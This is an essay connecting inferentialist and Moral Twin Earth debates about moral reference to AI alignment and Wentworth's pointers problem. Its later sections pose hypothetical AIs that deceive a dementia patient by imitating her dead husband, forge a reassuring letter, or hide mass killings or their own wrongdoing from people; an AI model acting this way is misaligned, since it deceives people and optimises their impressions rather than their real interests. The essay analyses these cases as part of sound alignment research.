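Inferentialists try to explain meaning without starting from reference. The philosopher Robert Brandom, who developed the view in the 1990s, holds that a word's meaning comes from the inferences a community treats as correct. Many of these, such as the inference from "this is an apple" to "this is a fruit", do not depend on logical form. Arai and Tsugawa (2024) argue in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* that the view suits language models because these models learn patterns of inference from text without being given logical rules.

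Brandom distinguishes three versions:

- Weak inferentialism holds that a word needs a role in inference to have a meaning, but may need other things too.
- Strong inferentialism holds that such a role is enough, provided it includes the circumstances in which people may use the word and the consequences of using it. Seeing a red light is a circumstance for saying "red", and stopping the car can be a consequence.
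- Hyper-inferentialism holds that inferences from sentences to other sentences are enough on their own.

Brandom defends strong inferentialism. Arai and Tsugawa think that text-only models may fit hyper-inferentialism but not strong inferentialism, because these models have no perceptual experience. They think models that also process images could fit strong inferentialism.

The invented passage could give "tove" its whole meaning only if hyper-inferentialism were true, because the passage contains only sentences. Under weak inferentialism, the passage could contribute part of the meaning. Under strong inferentialism, it could describe the right circumstances and consequences but could not supply them. Moral functionalism is close to strong inferentialism here, because it includes links from non-moral facts and links to conduct. A model that can send emails or run programs also comes closer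 to meeting the strong version's requirements, since its judgements can have consequences outside the text, but those consequences come from its training and software, not the prompt.

Hyper-inferentialism is most plausible for logical words. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that relations to other expressions fully capture the meaning of "and". This is compatible with the example of the logic gate that computes AND or OR depending on which voltage counts as true, because inference has a direction that the gate lacks. "The cup is red and full" implies that the cup is red, while "the cup is red or full" does not, so anyone who knows which inferences people accept can tell "and" from "or". But exchanging "tove" with "blick", along with their companions, leaves every inference in the passage valid, so a reader needs another kind of direction, from judgement to action, to tell them apart.

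Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore's objection to such theories matters a great deal for value words. People who think brown cows are dangerous infer "dangerous" from "brown cow", but this inference seems to reflect a belief about cows, not the meaning of "brown cow". If every accepted inference contributed to meaning, people with different beliefs would mean different things by the same words. Arai and Tsugawa reply, following the philosopher W. V. Quine, that nobody can clearly separate truths of meaning from truths of fact, and that models learn both from text in the same way.

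That reply creates a problem in ethics. Suppose that, for some people, the inference from "she can easily afford to give" to "she ought to give" is part of what "ought" means. Anyone who rejects the inference then means something else by "ought" and isn't contradicting them. But people who argue about charity seem to contradict each other.

### Moral Twin Earth

Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons turned this worry into a thought experiment in the early 1990s. It builds on an earlier one by Putnam, who imagined a planet where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different composition, XYZ. When the planet's inhabitants say "water", they refer to XYZ. If one of them says "Water is XYZ" and a visitor from Earth says "Water is H₂O", both are right, because they are talking about different liquids.

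Horgan and Timmons first aimed their argument at Richard Boyd, who held that moral words refer to natural properties in a similar way. The blog post *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) gives a simple version of such a theory, in which "right" refers to whatever property of actions causally regulates people's praise and blame. Suppose that on Earth this property is maximising happiness. People on Moral Twin Earth also praise what they call "right", but conformity to certain duties regulates their praise.

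Elliott and Isserow (2024), in *Moral Kombat*, retell the story with Sonya from Earth and Kano from the other planet, and apply it to moral functionalism. Sonya says that giving to charity is obligatory, and Kano says that it is not. Each accepts the moral theory of their own planet. The argument then runs as follows:

1. According to the naturalist, a moral word refers to the property that regulates its use in a community, or that best fills its role in the community's moral theory.
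2. Sonya's and Kano's communities have different properties in that position.
3. So Sonya's "obligatory" and Kano's "obligatory" refer to different properties, and both speakers can be right, like the two people talking about water.
4. But Sonya and Kano disagree, and they can't both be right.
5. So the naturalist's account of moral words is wrong.

The fourth step depends on how alike the two communities are. Both use their moral words to reason about people's well-being, tend to act on their moral judgements, and usually give those judgements great weight when deciding what to do. Elliott and Isserow contrast this with a planet where people call an act "right" only if it involves hard exercise and say that "obligatory" acts build muscle. We would naturally conclude that those people were talking about fitness. The intuition behind the argument therefore seems to depend more on a word's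 practical role than on the exact acts to which people apply it.

Jorn Sonderholm argued in 2013 that such intuitions about meaning are unreliable. Horgan and Timmons reply to his argument in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*.

### Disagreeing without meaning the same thing

A functionalist, who holds that a moral word refers to whatever comes closest to filling its role, can first question whether the story is possible. If the two communities' theories are very similar, the same property may come closest for both, in which case Sonya and Kano are talking about the same thing. If the theories are too different, the intuition that Sonya and Kano disagree fades. As Elliott and Isserow note, it isn't obvious that any two theories are different enough to pick out different properties but similar enough to preserve that intuition.

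In their own reply, they grant that Sonya and Kano refer to different properties, but deny that this makes the dispute merely verbal. They use several cases to separate what people say from what they believe. In one, Kano appears to approve of torturing puppies, but the dispute proves to be merely verbal when Sonya learns that "torture" means "play with" in his language. In another, Kano says that torturing conscious beings for fun is fine, but by "conscious" he means "able to speak". Sonya misunderstood him, but they still disagree, because he approves of torturing beings that can speak and she objects.

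Elliott and Isserow argue that the dispute about charity resembles the second case. Sonya believes that giving is obligatory and that there are usually especially weighty reasons to give, apart from self-interest. Kano's word has the same connection with weighty reasons, so when he says that giving is not obligatory, he presumably denies that such reasons exist. Their beliefs therefore conflict, even if the sentences they utter are both true.

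The reply works well against the argument as Horgan and Timmons present it, but it assumes that Sonya and Kano share the concepts of a reason and of what one ought to do all things considered. Elliott and Isserow argue that these concepts are not specifically moral. But the concepts still guide action, so one can retell the story about them. Suppose the people on Kano's planet weigh up everything and then do what they "ought" to do, but their "ought" refers to a different property from Sonya's. Elliott and Isserow's strategy would then need another concept that people on both planets share, and it is hard to think of one.

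### Does guiding action fix reference?

Ralph Wedgwood proposed an answer in *Conceptual Role Semantics for Moral Terms* (2001) that applies directly to the all-things-considered "ought". He explains such words through a rule for practical reasoning. Roughly, anyone who judges that one act is a better thing for them to do than another is committed to preferring the first. The word "better" then refers to the relation that makes this rule a good one to follow. That relation holds between two acts when it would be a mistake to prefer the second.

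The word "and" works similarly. Its rules let people infer each part from the whole and the whole from both parts, and only one truth table guarantees that these inferences lead from true premises to true conclusions. If Wedgwood is right, two communities with the same practical rule for "better" must refer to the same relation, whatever acts they call better. Sonya and Kano would therefore really disagree, and at least one of them would be wrong.

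The account's weak point is its use of the word "mistake". Truth provides a common standard for judging the rules for "and". Practical reasoning needs a common standard too, because without one the same rule could make a value word refer to different relations in different communities. Wedgwood holds that there is such a standard and doesn't try to explain it in non-normative terms. Someone who doubts that practical reasoning has a single aim for all creatures will find this hard to accept, particularly if those creatures include machines.

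Other philosophers argue that the world also helps determine what a word refers to. David Lewis suggested that some properties are easier to refer to than others because they mark real similarities between things. "Green" could in principle mean "green until the year 2100 and blue afterwards", which fits everything people have said so far, but plain green is the more natural property. On this view, a word refers to the property that best combines naturalness with fit to how people use the word. Philosophers call this reference magnetism, because natural properties seem to attract words whose use roughly fits them. Mark van Roojen and others have applied it to Moral Twin Earth. If one moral property is much more natural than similar ones, both communities could refer to it, even though each misapplies its word in some cases.

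Magnetism explains well why a few samples are enough to teach someone "gold" or "tree", but whether it helps with "right" is less clear. The property that "right" refers to has to be natural enough to outweigh a community's settled use, and maximising happiness and conforming to duty seem about equally natural. Someone who thinks one marks a deeper similarity between acts may think so because they already believe it is what matters morally.

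In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), Matti Eklund raises the general question by imagining a community whose words "good", "right" and "ought" guide deliberation exactly as the English words do but are true of different acts. Its members could always knowingly do what is "right" in their sense and still often fail to do what is right. If such a community is possible, it is hard even to state what divides its members from English speakers. An English speaker who asks which words people ought to use has already used the English "ought", and the other community can ask the same question with its own word and get the opposite answer.

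Eklund argues that some realists, those who think reality itself favours certain ways of acting, have to deny that two words could have the same normative role but refer to different things. Otherwise, a community whose value words had the same roles as ours but different referents could live by them without making any mistake it could recognise in its own terms. One way to rule this out would be to hold, with Wedgwood, that normative role determines reference.

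### A machine that agrees until the case is new

An AI could be in a similar position. Suppose a model looks after the residents of a care home. In every training case, the good act was also the one that gave the most comfort, such as relieving pain or keeping a lonely person company. The model calls these acts good and does them. Then a woman with dementia asks to speak to her husband, who has died. The model judges that it would be good to imitate him on a video call, and does so. Suppose this is wrong because it deceives her.

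The accounts of reference describe the model's judgement differently:

| What determines reference | What the model's "good" refers to | Is its judgement mistaken? |
|---|---|---|
| The property that regulated its use of the word | Probably comfort, or the raters' approval | Perhaps not, in its own sense |
| The best fit for the word's role in its own moral beliefs | Goodness, if those beliefs are close enough to people's | Yes, if they are |
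| Practical role | Goodness | Yes |
| Fit with use and naturalness together | Goodness, if it is natural enough | Yes, if it is |

On all four accounts, the model makes the call. Even if Wedgwood is right that practical role fixes reference, it follows only that the model is wrong about goodness, not that it will act well. An engineer who wants the model to behave differently has to do more than show that it means the same thing by "good" as everyone else.

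Reference could still affect how a model responds to new evidence. A model that refers to goodness and aims to do what is good, whatever that turns out to be, has a reason to take account of evidence that deceiving the woman is wrong. A model whose "good" refers to comfort can accept that the call deceives her but treat this as irrelevant unless the deception is likely to upset her later. More information would make it better at providing comfort. But the first model also has to recognise the evidence, and having a word with the right referent doesn't give it that ability.

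The borrowing accounts support the first description. A model that learned "good" from human text, and intends to use it as people do, might refer to goodness even if comfort dominated its later training. Anthropic relies on something similar when it intends the ethical words in Claude's constitution to have their ordinary meaning. But one part of a model could inherit the word's reference while another, separately trained part selects the comforting act.

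### The pointers problem

The alignment researcher John Wentworth describes a related difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. He starts with an idealised person who has a model of the world and chooses actions to maximise the expected value of u(X), where X is the variables in the model and u measures how good a state of those variables is for the person. Most of these variables are latent, meaning the person infers them and never observes them directly. People see light and hear sounds, but they care about trees, friends and whether a smiling person is really happy.

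They also care about the true values of these variables, not just their own estimates. Wentworth's examples include hoping that somebody who went missing ten years ago is living a happy life. Suppose a man has this hope about a friend, and an AI that wants to help him has three options:

| Action | Chance that the friend is happy | Chance the man would estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50% | 50% |
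| Find her and help her without telling him | 80% | 50% |
| Forge a cheerful letter from her | 50% | 95% |

If u is 1 when the friend is happy and 0 when she is not, helping her gives the highest expected value. An AI that had learned to maximise the man's later estimate would forge the letter instead. Wentworth gives another case, in which an AI asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds. They give low ranks to worlds where mass graves appear in the news, and the AI concludes that they want mass killings kept out of the news.

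Asking people to rank actions instead would help the man, who would presumably prefer the second option to the third if the AI described them honestly. But Wentworth points out that this works only if people can predict the actions' consequences and have concepts that fit them. Someone from an earlier century could not usefully rank proposals for genetic engineering.

The AI therefore needs to know what the variables in people's heads correspond to, either in the world or in its own model of it. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. If the AI uses the human model, its predictions will be as poor as people's. If it uses a better model, the variables that human values depend on may not appear in it. Some may not correspond to anything. For example, if there are no ghosts, an AI can't satisfy a person's wish for ghosts to be happy.

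Wentworth is more hopeful about trees, because examining one tree tells an observer a good deal about others, so even an AI with a very different model of the world would have reason to notice the pattern. This argument resembles reference magnetism and has a similar problem with value words. Lying, theft and neglect have little in common that would help a machine predict anything, except that people condemn them. The most useful pattern for prediction may therefore be what people condemn, and a machine that took "wrong" to refer to that pattern would have a motive to hide its wrongdoing instead of avoiding it.

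Moral Twin Earth gives a reason to doubt Wentworth's view that the conceptual difficulty lies in the pointers and not in the values. Sonya and Kano could agree completely about what happiness, promises and poverty are, and about where to find them, and still disagree about charity. An AI with perfect pointers to these things would still need the right function u, which determines how much each of them matters. As Wentworth himself explains, people's behaviour does not reveal u, because a person may care about the happiness of strangers whom their choices will never affect, and those choices then provide no evidence of how much they care.

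Alignment would therefore need at least three things beyond a shared role for "good". The AI's concepts would have to refer to the things people care about. Its judgements would have to depend on those things in the right way, even in unfamiliar cases. It would also have to act on the things themselves rather than on anyone's impression of them.

None of this strictly requires that "good" refer to a property. Some philosophers, such as J. L. Mackie, have argued that moral properties as people conceive of them don't exist. If they are right, goodness doesn't exist any more than ghosts do. But the missing friend would still exist, and an AI could help her instead of forging the letter.
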